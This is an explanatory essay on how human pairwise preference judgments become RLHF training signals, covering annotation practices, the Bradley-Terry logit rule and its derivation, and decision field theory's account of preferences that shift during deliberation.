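# Pairwise preference judgments and preferences that shift during deliberation

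## How a human choice between two responses becomes a training signal

In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses the better of two options. AI developers collect large numbers of these choices to train language models. A person, called an annotator, reads two answers that a model has written to the same prompt and picks one, and the pick becomes training data. The usual method treats each pick as a noisy measurement of a fixed difference in how much the annotator values the two answers. But in decision field theory and related psychological models, a preference builds up while a person thinks and can change direction before they choose. If people compare AI answers this way, a choice recorded at one moment may leave out something that matters.

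### From comparisons to a trained model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful or safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant way to improve its helpfulness and safety. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward, which its environment normally supplies. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the environment's reward with one based on the judgments of a human overseer, who compared short segments of the system's behaviour and said which was better. The early applications were simulated robots and Atari games.

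Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's, and the difference between the scores represents the log odds that a labeler would choose the preferred response. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce responses that scored higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned version. Labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original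 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues showed a labeler between four and nine responses at once and split the ranking into all its possible pairs, so many of the comparisons in their dataset were not made separately. One ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons, and misplacing a single response can make up to eight of them wrong.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same kind of data but uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Instead, it trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With either method, any problem with a label affects the finished system.

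### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer need a person to judge answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that must pass a test. They can reward the model for passing the check. Lambert, in the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, makes the same point about an engaging story, whose pace and plot no rule can verify.

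The labeler may be another language model. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, humans and models labeled responses to a sample of 300 prompts. Human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. Humans and models agreed at around that rate or higher, up to 90.33%, and the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. The high agreement among models could come from shared habits as easily as from accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labeled two well-known datasets, tends to favor its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Switching to AI labelers also leaves open what a human label means, since studies like *TaP* judge AI labelers by how often they match human ones.

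The balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. He adds that many teams new to the method skip human data because collecting it is slow and expensive, and he puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. But Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate, even though they had the strongest models. Businesses also pay for human comparisons to test models. Lambert reports that Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such testing. Human comparisons have probably become a smaller share of the training data, but they are still used for the questions whose answers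 nobody knows how to check.

### One label, from screen to dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected one of the early datasets. A crowdworker types a message to the model and sees two replies. In one example, the message asks for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One reply suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other brings up mayonnaise and claims that people use it as a weapon. The worker marks how strongly they favour one reply over the other, on what Lambert describes as an eight-point scale with no midpoint, and the conversation continues from the reply they chose.

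Most of the detail in a worker's judgment never reaches training. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference (on an eight-point scale, presumably the two middle positions). They treated the rest as binary and weighted them equally. Each remaining comparison consists of the conversation so far, a chosen reply and a rejected one.

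When several people label the same pair, someone has to combine their answers into one. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators score most pairs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, to keep annotators from avoiding a choice, so they could decline to choose only by marking both responses as invalid. For each pair, the team averaged the three scores closest to each other and rounded the result. Scores of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average to −0.33, which rounds to zero. The team excluded pairs that rounded to zero from training, which removed 22% of the samples. It also removed 10% of tasks because even the three closest scores lay more than two points apart.

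On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, the raw scores reached 0.489 and the filtered ones 0.878. The higher figure covers only the pairs left after the team removed the disagreements, so it doesn't measure how well annotators agree about pairs of responses in general.

Strength ratings are sometimes used in training. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the reward-model objective for HelpSteer2. The plain version, which ignores strength, scored 91.5 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the response that the test's makers marked as better. A version that required a wider gap between the two scores for stronger preferences also scored 91.5, and one that gave stronger preferences more weight scored 92.7. The ratings therefore seem to carry some usable information, but the gain is small and RewardBench is a doubtful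 measure. Wang and colleagues set it aside in the HelpSteer3 paper because it was close to saturated and contained artifacts that could bias its results.

Hardly any dataset records how the annotator reached a choice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of this information. They took 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, blurred the text, and had 300 participants uncover it with the mouse as they read, with three participants assigned to each pair. One participant, reading a pair about beef patties, dwelt on an odd phrase about mayonnaise as a weapon and then chose the reply that contained it. Because the label records only the choice, it would be the same if the participant had read straight past the phrase and chosen that reply anyway.

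Participants reread text in 54% of trials, most often in the response they ended up choosing. In about 18% of trials they moved back and forth between the two responses, and annotators who disagreed with each other about the pair did this more often. Those who disagreed also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Many participants did not finish reading the responses. The words they skipped tended to be near the end, and they skipped more of the response they went on to reject.

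De Langis and colleagues take looping as a sign of strong indecision, though they acknowledge that it may be caution. Cursor position can't distinguish between the two, because it shows which response a person was reading, not which one they were leaning towards. Uncovering text with a mouse is also slower and stranger than ordinary reading, as some participants in the pilot complained. Although the record is unusually detailed, it can't show whether participants later changed their minds about a pair, because they could not return to it.

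### Choice, judgment and preference

Preference data records only which response the annotator clicked. That choice may reflect a judgment of quality, meaning a belief about which response better meets some standard, or a preference in the ordinary sense, meaning the annotator likes one response more. Lambert's lecture cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and annotation gives some unusually clear examples of why.

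The clearest example of a choice that doesn't express liking is in Anthropic's own data. For one part of it, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and then choose the more harmful of its two replies, so the workers clicked on the response they judged to be worse.

Elsewhere the difference between judgment and liking is less visible because the two usually agree. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) separated them by showing annotators a pair of answers, one written by a real user of an online platform, and asking which looked more like a real user wrote it and which they would prefer to like or endorse. An annotator can choose a different answer for each question without contradiction.

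What annotators report depends heavily on their instructions. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers use their own idea of "helpful", while Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the writer of the prompt had wanted. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that agreement with OpenAI's own researchers was also one of four criteria for choosing those labelers. The HelpSteer3 guidelines are the most prescriptive. Annotators rate each response for overall helpfulness and keep their ranking consistent with that rating, then consider correctness, then clarity. They may use a search engine to check facts, and they must justify the ranking in a sentence or two without phrases such as "I think that". They mostly apply a rubric, although the "slightly better" option covers differences that are a matter of personal preference.

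The distinction matters for any claim that a preference shifted during deliberation. An annotator who looks up a date and changes their answer has corrected a judgment, because a fact makes the later answer better, whereas one who comes to prefer the second poem on rereading has not corrected anything. Whether the later answer should then replace the earlier one depends on what annotators' judgments are for, which Coyne finds that designers rarely specify.

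### Three ways the record could be wrong

A snapshot comparison is a pairwise comparison recorded once, with no indication of how long the annotator deliberated or whether they would later revise it. Nearly all the training data described above consists of snapshot comparisons.

The recorded order could be wrong if an annotator picks A but would have picked B after reading to the end or thinking a little longer. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Some of those workers would presumably have chosen differently had they tried the link. Skipping the end of a response could also lead to the wrong choice, but the evidence for this is weaker. de Langis and colleagues found that annotators who agreed had uncovered 58% of the words on average and those who disagreed 57%, so stopping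 early is not in itself a sign of a bad label.

A comparison could also record the right order but the wrong strength of preference. When every comparison counts the same, slight and strong preferences become identical data, and the reward model has to estimate strength from how often one kind of response beats another. That works only if responses that win more often are also more strongly preferred. Researchers can ask annotators to rate strength directly, as they did for HelpSteer3, but the ratings may partly reflect how a vendor trained its annotators. Two vendors supplied the annotators for HelpSteer3. Scores clustered around "better" on either side in the parts that one vendor handled, and around zero in the part that the other handled. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give firmer answers, though the prompts also differed.

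An annotator may also have had no settled preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that annotators often answer without holding any real opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants who repeated their comparisons after three days favoured the same response in only 68.0% of 75 cases. Lacking a settled preference is different from being indifferent, because a person can be quite sure that two responses are equally good. Most preference datasets cannot record either condition, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* notes that an option to declare indifference is uncommon. The HelpSteer3 guidelines tell annotators who consider two responses tied to prefer the shorter one slightly. The resulting label comes from a rule about length but looks like any other mild preference.

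These cases look the same in a stored label, but they affect the reward model differently. A reversed label pushes the model's score in the wrong direction, and a misjudged strength pushes it too far or not far enough. A label with no preference behind it may do little harm if annotators guess at random, because the guesses tend to cancel out over many pairs. But if the annotators all fall back on the same habit, the reward model learns that habit.

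## Random utility and the logit rule

The logit rule turns the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses into the probability that an annotator picks one over the other. It belongs to a family of models from psychology and economics called random utility models, in which each option has a fixed utility, every comparison adds random noise to each utility, and the person chooses the option with the higher total.

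### From handwriting samples to bus rides

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two samples on several occasions will not always pick the same one. Thurstone inferred that the impression a sample makes on a person fluctuates, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at the time. A sample's place on his scale is the impression it makes most often, and the distance between two samples follows from how often one is picked over the other.

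Thurstone's full formula allows impressions of some samples to vary more than impressions of others. It also allows impressions of two samples to rise and fall together, as when a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both. The simplest version, Case V, assumes that impressions of all samples vary equally, and Thurstone warned against assuming this without an experimental test.

Ernst Zermelo published a simpler formula, which came from chess, in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Each option has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. If an option's score is the logarithm of its strength, the chance of winning depends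 only on the difference between the two scores. The formula was convenient, but it did not explain why human choices should follow it.

R. Duncan Luce offered a reason for the formula in 1959 and extended it to larger sets of options. His choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is available. If the axiom holds, every option has a strength, and the probability of choosing it from any set is its share of the set's total strength. Luce argued for the axiom in simple decisions. He recognised that people often narrow down their options in stages and that, in complex decisions, the result probably depends on how they group the options.

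Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974, connected Luce's formula to the economic theory that people maximise utility. McFadden studied choices such as whether to travel by car or bus. In his model, utility depends on measurable attributes of each option, such as time and cost, so an analyst can predict choices from those attributes. A reward model predicts choices between responses from their text in much the same way.

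McFadden also reinterpreted the noise as what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. In *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes that he saw each person's choice as determined, while the psychologists saw it as inherently random.

### Deriving the rule

Let s(A) and s(B) be the fixed utilities of two responses, and let ε(A) and ε(B) be the noise terms. Suppose the noise terms are independent and both follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities. The probability that a Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

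The annotator chooses A when s(A) + ε(A) is greater than s(B) + ε(B). Rearranging, this happens when ε(B) − ε(A) is less than s(A) − s(B), so the choice depends on the difference between the noise terms. To find the probability that this difference is below some number d, hold ε(A) at a value x, take the probability that ε(B) is below x + d, and average over all the values x could have:

P(ε(B) − ε(A) < d) = ∫ exp(−exp(−x − d)) · exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)) dx

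The integral runs over all real x. Substituting t = exp(−x) simplifies it to an integral over t from zero to infinity:

∫ exp(−t · (1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the logistic function. Putting s(A) − s(B) in place of d gives the logit rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 0.8 and the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 0.69. The odds are about 2.2 to 1.

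Thurstone used normal noise, which leads to the probit rule instead. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, so the probability of choosing A comes from the cumulative normal curve. The two rules give similar answers: if the noise difference has the same standard deviation in both, a gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 under the logit rule and 0.67 under the probit rule. They differ most, proportionally, when one option is far ahead. With a gap of 5, the weaker option wins about 0.7% of the time under the logit rule and 0.3% under the probit rule. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

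Each kind of noise has a possible psychological explanation. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution is close to normal, whereas if it is the strongest of them, its distribution is often close to Gumbel. But a good fit of the logit rule is weak evidence about how annotators reached their choices, and it can't confirm the explanation based on the strongest stimulus. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that independent, identically distributed noise has to be Gumbel (he called it Weibull) to produce Luce's rule for sets of any size. For pairs alone, the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution also produces the rule. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty ways to derive the same formula, some of which don't involve noisy utilities.

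### Training a reward model on differences

For each comparison in a reward model's training data, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt, r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function. If the score were a weighted sum of a response's features, minimising this loss would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Reward models replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

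With scores of 1.0 and 0.2, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.17 if they chose the other. A surprising choice also changes the scores more, because the change in the score gap is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected response, which is 0.31 in the expected case and 0.69 in the surprising one. If 69 of 100 annotators chose the higher-scoring response, these changes would cancel out at a gap of 0.8.

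Preference datasets contain far fewer than 100 labels for each pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with a public arena that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million votes, with over 26,000 comparisons for the average model. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. If the network could adjust that pair's scores freely, training on the single label would push them apart without limit. But the same network has to score thousands of similar responses, some of which lost their comparisons, which limits the gap. The size of a gap therefore depends mostly on how consistently annotators chose one kind of response over another.

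Filtering can change how consistent the choices are. For example, Bai and colleagues discarded slight preferences, which probably left a more consistent set of choices. That would widen the gaps between the reward model's scores even though nobody's preferences had changed.

### The zero point and the unit

Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so scores of 101.0 and 100.2 predict the same choices as 1.0 and 0.2. Comparisons can therefore determine scores only up to an added constant. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. We then can't tell from the data whether a good answer to one question is better than a poor answer to another, although the network will still give both a score.

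*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry score reflects relative preference, so developers have no natural threshold above which a response is good enough.

If the noise were twice as large, the utilities would have to be twice as far apart to produce the same choices. Choices alone aren't enough to estimate the noise and the utility gap separately, so the usual formula sets the noise scale to 1 and measures every gap in that unit. A gap therefore measures the strength of a preference only relative to how inconsistently annotators expressed it. For example, a gap of 0.8 could come from a mild preference expressed consistently or a strong one expressed inconsistently.

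### What the rule takes for granted

If each response has a fixed utility, all the responses to a prompt fall on a single scale from worst to best. This implies stochastic transitivity. If annotators choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Under the logit rule, the first two rates determine the third, because utility gaps add and the odds therefore multiply. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A should beat C about 83% of the time. An annotator may still make circular choices by chance, but the model can't represent a stable pattern in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

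The noise must also be independent across responses, which is doubtful when two responses are similar. McFadden gives the example of people evenly divided between a bicycle and a pony. If they are also offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, about half should still choose the pony, but Luce's rule gives each option a third. Someone who prefers the pony to the red bicycle would also prefer it to the blue one, so the noise in the two bicycles' utilities is correlated.

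The same problem can occur with pairs. Suppose two responses are identical except that one contains a typo, and 95% of annotators choose the clean version. The logit rule turns this into a large utility gap of about 2.9. If the version with the typo ties with a third response written in a completely different style, the rule predicts that the clean version will also beat the third response 95% of the time. But a large gap can arise just because two responses are easy to compare. The typo might hardly matter against the third response, because most annotators would choose on style.

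McFadden describes a model that handles this better, in which people differ in how they weight each attribute and the noise in a comparison grows with the difference between the options' attributes. Standard reward models instead use one noise scale for every comparison, much like Thurstone's Case V. If annotators were twice as inconsistent about poems as about recipes, a true gap of 0.8 between two poems would produce a choice probability of only 0.60, and the reward model would rank the poems correctly but learn a gap of 0.4, half the true size.

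### Where the noise comes from

The probability may reflect differences between annotators. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, describe a public utility that everyone shares and a private utility unique to each person. On this reading, a probability of 0.69 means that 69% of annotators prefer A. Each annotator would answer the same way every time, and the probability doesn't measure how much any of them cares.

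Thurstone was describing fluctuation within one person. If his interpretation applies to annotation, a probability of 0.69 means that the same annotator would choose A about 69 times out of 100. That is closer to a measure of how firmly the annotator prefers A, though it still depends on how erratic their judgments are.

The noise may also stand for features the analyst has left out. An annotator might always reject a response with a certain factual error, but the choice looks random if the reward model can't detect the error. The 0.69 then reflects the model's limited information, and a better model would give a probability closer to 0 or 1 for the same annotator.

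We can't distinguish between these explanations with only one choice per person. McFadden noted that a single person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utilities, each of whom chooses once. Asking the same people again helps because fixed private tastes would produce the same answer each time. Missing features would too, provided that the annotator's knowledge and circumstances stay the same.

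In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, answers to repeated comparisons matched only 68% of the time. An annotator with a steady 80% chance of choosing the same favourite on each occasion would produce exactly this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Differences between people can't explain the reversals. But the sample is small, and some participants may have changed their minds permanently, which would violate the assumption of a fixed utility rather than add noise around it.

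The formula does not include deliberation time, so a choice made after five seconds contributes the same term to the loss as one made after five minutes. If thinking longer made annotators more consistent, the noise would shrink during deliberation and the same utilities would produce a larger score gap. There would be no single utility for the score to estimate if deliberation changed how much annotators valued each response. Models in which evidence accumulates over time can also lead to the logit rule, but we can't tell from a fitted score how long anyone thought.

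### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues ask what developers must assume to use the Bradley-Terry model for annotation. They derive the logit rule by assuming that every response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator chooses by comparing those utilities after adding personal biases, and that the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and they acknowledge that the same model also follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. They also prove that, under technical conditions on the network and the true utility, a Bradley-Terry reward model recovers the true utilities up to an added constant as the number of comparisons grows. This theorem supports the method only if responses have fixed utilities to recover.

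They then argue that developers may not need utilities at all. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. Changing the scores doesn't change the selection as long as their order stays the same, so the reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. It can learn to do this without the exact logistic form, as long as annotators choose the truly better response more often than not and do so more reliably as the gap between the responses widens.

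This led Sun and colleagues to train a classifier on individual responses instead. It predicts whether a response won its comparison, and its log odds serve as the response's score. They compared such classifiers with Bradley-Terry models using best-of-500 sampling on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The classifiers generally did better and were more robust to mislabeled comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

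The annotators in these experiments were simulated. An existing reward model supplied the true scores, and the simulation added errors that became rarer as the score gap widened. Every response had a fixed utility by design. The results show how the methods perform when annotators make random mistakes, but not when their preferences shift.

The argument about order is convincing for best-of-N sampling, but it doesn't extend to the usual form of RLHF, which penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Zhang and Ying give the standard formula for the ideal result, which DPO also uses: each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled. With a penalty weight of 1, a reward gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 2.2. Doubling every reward keeps the order but raises that factor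 to nearly 5. Mistakes about the strength of a preference therefore affect how far training moves the model, even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

Later work has relaxed the assumption that the noise has a fixed shape. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability distribution over a set of ratings, and trains the model to make the chosen response's rating likely to exceed the rejected one's. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same shape. If the shape can vary, one response's distribution can be wider than another's, or have two peaks where annotators disagree. A further version addresses the missing zero point by adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" that tie the ratings to absolute quality.

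The evidence that this predicts preferences better is mixed. A 32-billion-parameter version without the quality labels averaged 68.5 on three benchmarks, and a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model averaged 64.3. But the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the three, and the two systems were built on different language models. The new method is also trained on the same kind of record, so a wide distribution could reflect either disagreement between annotators or one annotator's indecision.

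## Decision field theory: preference as a state that evolves

In decision field theory, a response's chance of winning a comparison depends on how long the annotator thinks, whereas under the logit rule it does not. *Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) introduced the theory for choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) extended it to three or more options, and *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) presented the different versions in one notation.

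Someone choosing between two cars might think about quality for a while, then running costs, then quality again. At each moment, their preference moves a little towards the car that is better on whatever they are thinking about. They buy the car they prefer when they stop thinking.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose an annotator is comparing two AI answers. Answer A is clearer and answer B is more accurate. The theory starts with the annotator's own evaluation of each answer on each attribute. These form a grid called the value matrix, M:

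| | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 |
| Answer B | 3 | 5 |

The values stay fixed while the annotator's attention fluctuates. W(t) gives the attention weight of each attribute at time t. In the simplest version, which Roe and colleagues use, the person attends to one attribute at a time, so that attribute has a weight of 1 and the other 0. Suppose our annotator attends to clarity with probability 0.7 at each step and to accuracy with probability 0.3, regardless of what they attended to before. Multiplying M by W(t) gives one column of the grid, either 5 and 3 for clarity or 2 and 5 for accuracy.

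The contrast matrix, C, turns these evaluations into comparisons. It takes each response's value and subtracts the average value of the other responses, which for two responses is simply the difference between them. The result is the valence, the momentary advantage of one response over the other on the attribute that has the annotator's attention:

V(t) = C M W(t)

While the annotator thinks about clarity, A has a valence of 2 and B has a valence of −2. While they think about accuracy, A's valence is −3 and B's is 3.

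The preference state, P(t), holds the current strength of preference for each response. At each step, the annotator keeps part of the old state and adds the new valence:

P(t + h) = S P(t) + V(t + h)

h is the length of a step, and S is the feedback matrix, which controls memory and competition. The numbers on its diagonal determine how much of its own strength each response keeps. The numbers off the diagonal are usually negative, so a strong response weakens its rivals. Let's use 0.85 for memory and −0.05 for competition. If the annotator starts neutral, B's state is always the negative of A's, so we only need to follow A. Competition then adds 0.05 to A's memory, so A's new state is 0.9 times its old state plus the new valence.

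| Step | Attention | Valence of A | Preference state of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clarity | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Clarity | 2 | 0.9 × 2.00 + 2 = 3.80 |
| 3 | Accuracy | −3 | 0.9 × 3.80 − 3 = 0.42 |
| 4 | Accuracy | −3 | 0.9 × 0.42 − 3 = −2.62 |

After two steps on clarity, A is well ahead. One step on accuracy removes most of the lead, and a second puts B in front, even though the annotator's opinion of each answer's clarity and accuracy has not changed. Recent thoughts also count for more than old ones. By step 4, the first valence has shrunk to 0.9³, or 73%, of its original size.

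With constant attention and no memory, the theory reduces to the classic model in which people weight each attribute by its importance and add the results. In that model, A is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 and B is worth 3.6, so the annotator would always choose A. Decision field theory keeps those averages but lets the choice vary, mostly because attention shifts. Roe and colleagues also add some noise for minor attributes the analyst has left out.

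### Deadlines and thresholds

The theory also has two rules for when deliberation ends. One is a fixed deadline, where the person picks whichever option is ahead when time runs out. In the example, the label goes to A if the deadline is at step 3 and to B if it is at step 4.

Under the other rule, the person keeps thinking until the preference state for one option reaches a threshold, and then chooses that option. In the example, the annotator would choose A at step 2 if the threshold were 3.5, but would still be undecided at step 4 if it were 5. Annotators who submit a comparison when they feel ready are closer to this rule, although a time limit could cut them off.

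The threshold controls a trade-off between speed and consistency. In one of Busemeyer and Diederich's calculations, a person with a threshold of 1 decides in about 1 unit of time and chooses the option they favour on average in 58% of decisions. Raising the threshold to 2.5 increases that share to 69% and the average time to nearly 6 units. People presumably set a high threshold for important decisions and a low one when they are in a hurry, so an annotator with a quota to fill has a reason to set it low.

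Busemeyer and Diederich suggest treating a rating of preference strength as a reading of the preference state, with some measurement error. But under the threshold rule, a person always stops deliberating at about the same state, whether the choice was easy or hard. If annotators rated strength at that moment, they would give every pair nearly the same rating. Ratings that differ between pairs must therefore draw on something else, such as how long the choice took or what the annotator thought about afterwards.

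The basic theory also doesn't include a way for a person to report a tie. Busemeyer and Diederich describe an extension for pricing tasks in which a person may stop and report indifference whenever the preference state passes through zero. In this extension, someone who favours one option on average might still report a tie because they happened to stop when the state was at zero.

### A Thurstone model that changes with time

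At any fixed deadline, decision field theory is a version of Thurstone's model. The preference state is a sum of many small random contributions, so its distribution approaches the normal curve. The annotator chooses A if A's state is higher than B's at the deadline, T:

P(A over B at time T) = Φ(d(T) / s(T))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, d(T) is the average difference between the two preference states at the deadline, and s(T) is the standard deviation of that difference. Thurstone's model has the same form, but its average and standard deviation are fixed.

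In the running example, A's average valence is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, and the variance of its valence is 5.25. After n steps, A's preference state has these properties:

mean = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

variance = 5.25 × (1 − 0.81ⁿ) / 0.19

After 10 steps, the mean is 3.3 and the standard deviation is 4.9, so the annotator chooses A about 75% of the time. This rises to about 80% after 20 steps and levels off at about 83% with unlimited time. The normal curve is a poor approximation for the first few steps. Applying the logit rule to these choices would give a utility gap of about 1.1 after 10 steps and 1.6 after unlimited deliberation. The annotator's values and average attention are the same in both cases, so the estimated gap partly measures how long the annotator had to think.

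More time makes this annotator more consistent, but it does not change which answer they favour on average. A's average valence is positive at every step, so its average preference state is positive too. The switch to B in the worked example was a temporary fluctuation. Time pressure can reverse the average preference only if attention follows some order, as in Diederich's version, where people start with the most important attribute.

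### Three or more responses

With more than two options, decision field theory departs from random utility models even if deliberation time never varies. Two properties are relevant to the comparison. Independence from irrelevant alternatives, in the form that Busemeyer and Diederich use, requires that if people choose A at least as often as B from the pair, they also do so when other options are available. Luce's rule implies this. Regularity is weaker and requires only that adding an option never increases the share of an existing option. Any random utility model satisfies regularity as long as the utilities don't depend on what else is available, because if A has the highest utility of three options, it also has the highest utility in any pair that includes it.

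McFadden's example of the pony and the two bicycles shows how independence can fail. Psychologists call this the similarity effect, because a new option takes more choices from an option it resembles than from one it doesn't. Decision field theory attributes the effect to attention. Suppose an annotator sees two nearly identical clear answers and one accurate answer. Thinking about clarity favors both clear answers, so they split the resulting choices, while thinking about accuracy favors only the accurate answer.

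Busemeyer and Diederich calculated an example with this structure. With a threshold of 1, the first option beats the dissimilar one by 58% to 42% when only those two are available. When a near-copy of the first option is added, the dissimilar option leads with 40%, and the other two get 31% and 29%. With a threshold of 2.5, the first option stays ahead of the dissimilar one among the three, by 37% to 29%. The same person could therefore violate independence when choosing quickly but not when choosing slowly.

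The attraction effect violates regularity. Suppose someone adds answer D, which resembles A but is slightly less clear and accurate. Almost nobody chooses D, but people choose A more often than before. Roe and colleagues cite experiments by Huber, Payne and Puto, who found this effect in 1982 whether A was initially less popular than B, equally popular or more popular.

The explanation in decision field theory depends on the feedback matrix. Roe and colleagues assume that similar options compete more strongly than dissimilar ones. D compares badly with the others, so its preference state becomes negative. Its link to A is also negative, so multiplying the two gives a positive number, which raises A's state. If D's state is −4 and the link is −0.025, for example, A gains 0.1 at every step. B's link to D is much weaker, at −0.001, so B gains only 0.004. In one of Roe and colleagues' simulations,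 A and B were each chosen half the time when they were the only options, and A's share rose to 69% when D was added. In another, A's share rose from 55% to 65% when the inferior option was close to A, but the effect disappeared once the two were far enough apart. It also disappeared when Roe and colleagues removed the competition between options.

People also tend to favour an option that lies between two extremes, which is called the compromise effect. Roe and colleagues simulated three options that each won half of their pairwise comparisons. When all three were available, the middle option won 48% of the time and the extremes won 27% and 25%. Competition with the middle option tends to make the extremes rise and fall together, so they split their wins.

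Earlier models could explain some of these effects but not all three. Amos Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model, in which people discard options one attribute at a time, produces the similarity effect but satisfies regularity. A later model by Tversky and Itamar Simonson produces the other two effects but not similarity. The best argument for decision field theory is that it produces all three with one mechanism. This evidence is limited, though, because Roe and colleagues chose parameter values that reproduce known patterns and did not fit the model to individual people's choices. They did show that a wide range of values for competition and noise produces all three effects. But they noted that nobody had yet tested the theory's predictions about timing by interrupting people at set points as they formed a preference.

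### What pairs alone can show

Testing independence or regularity requires comparing choices from a small set with choices from a larger one. A dataset of only separate pairs has no larger set, so it can't reveal a violation of either. Even if every annotator were subject to the attraction effect, it would never appear when they saw just two responses at a time.

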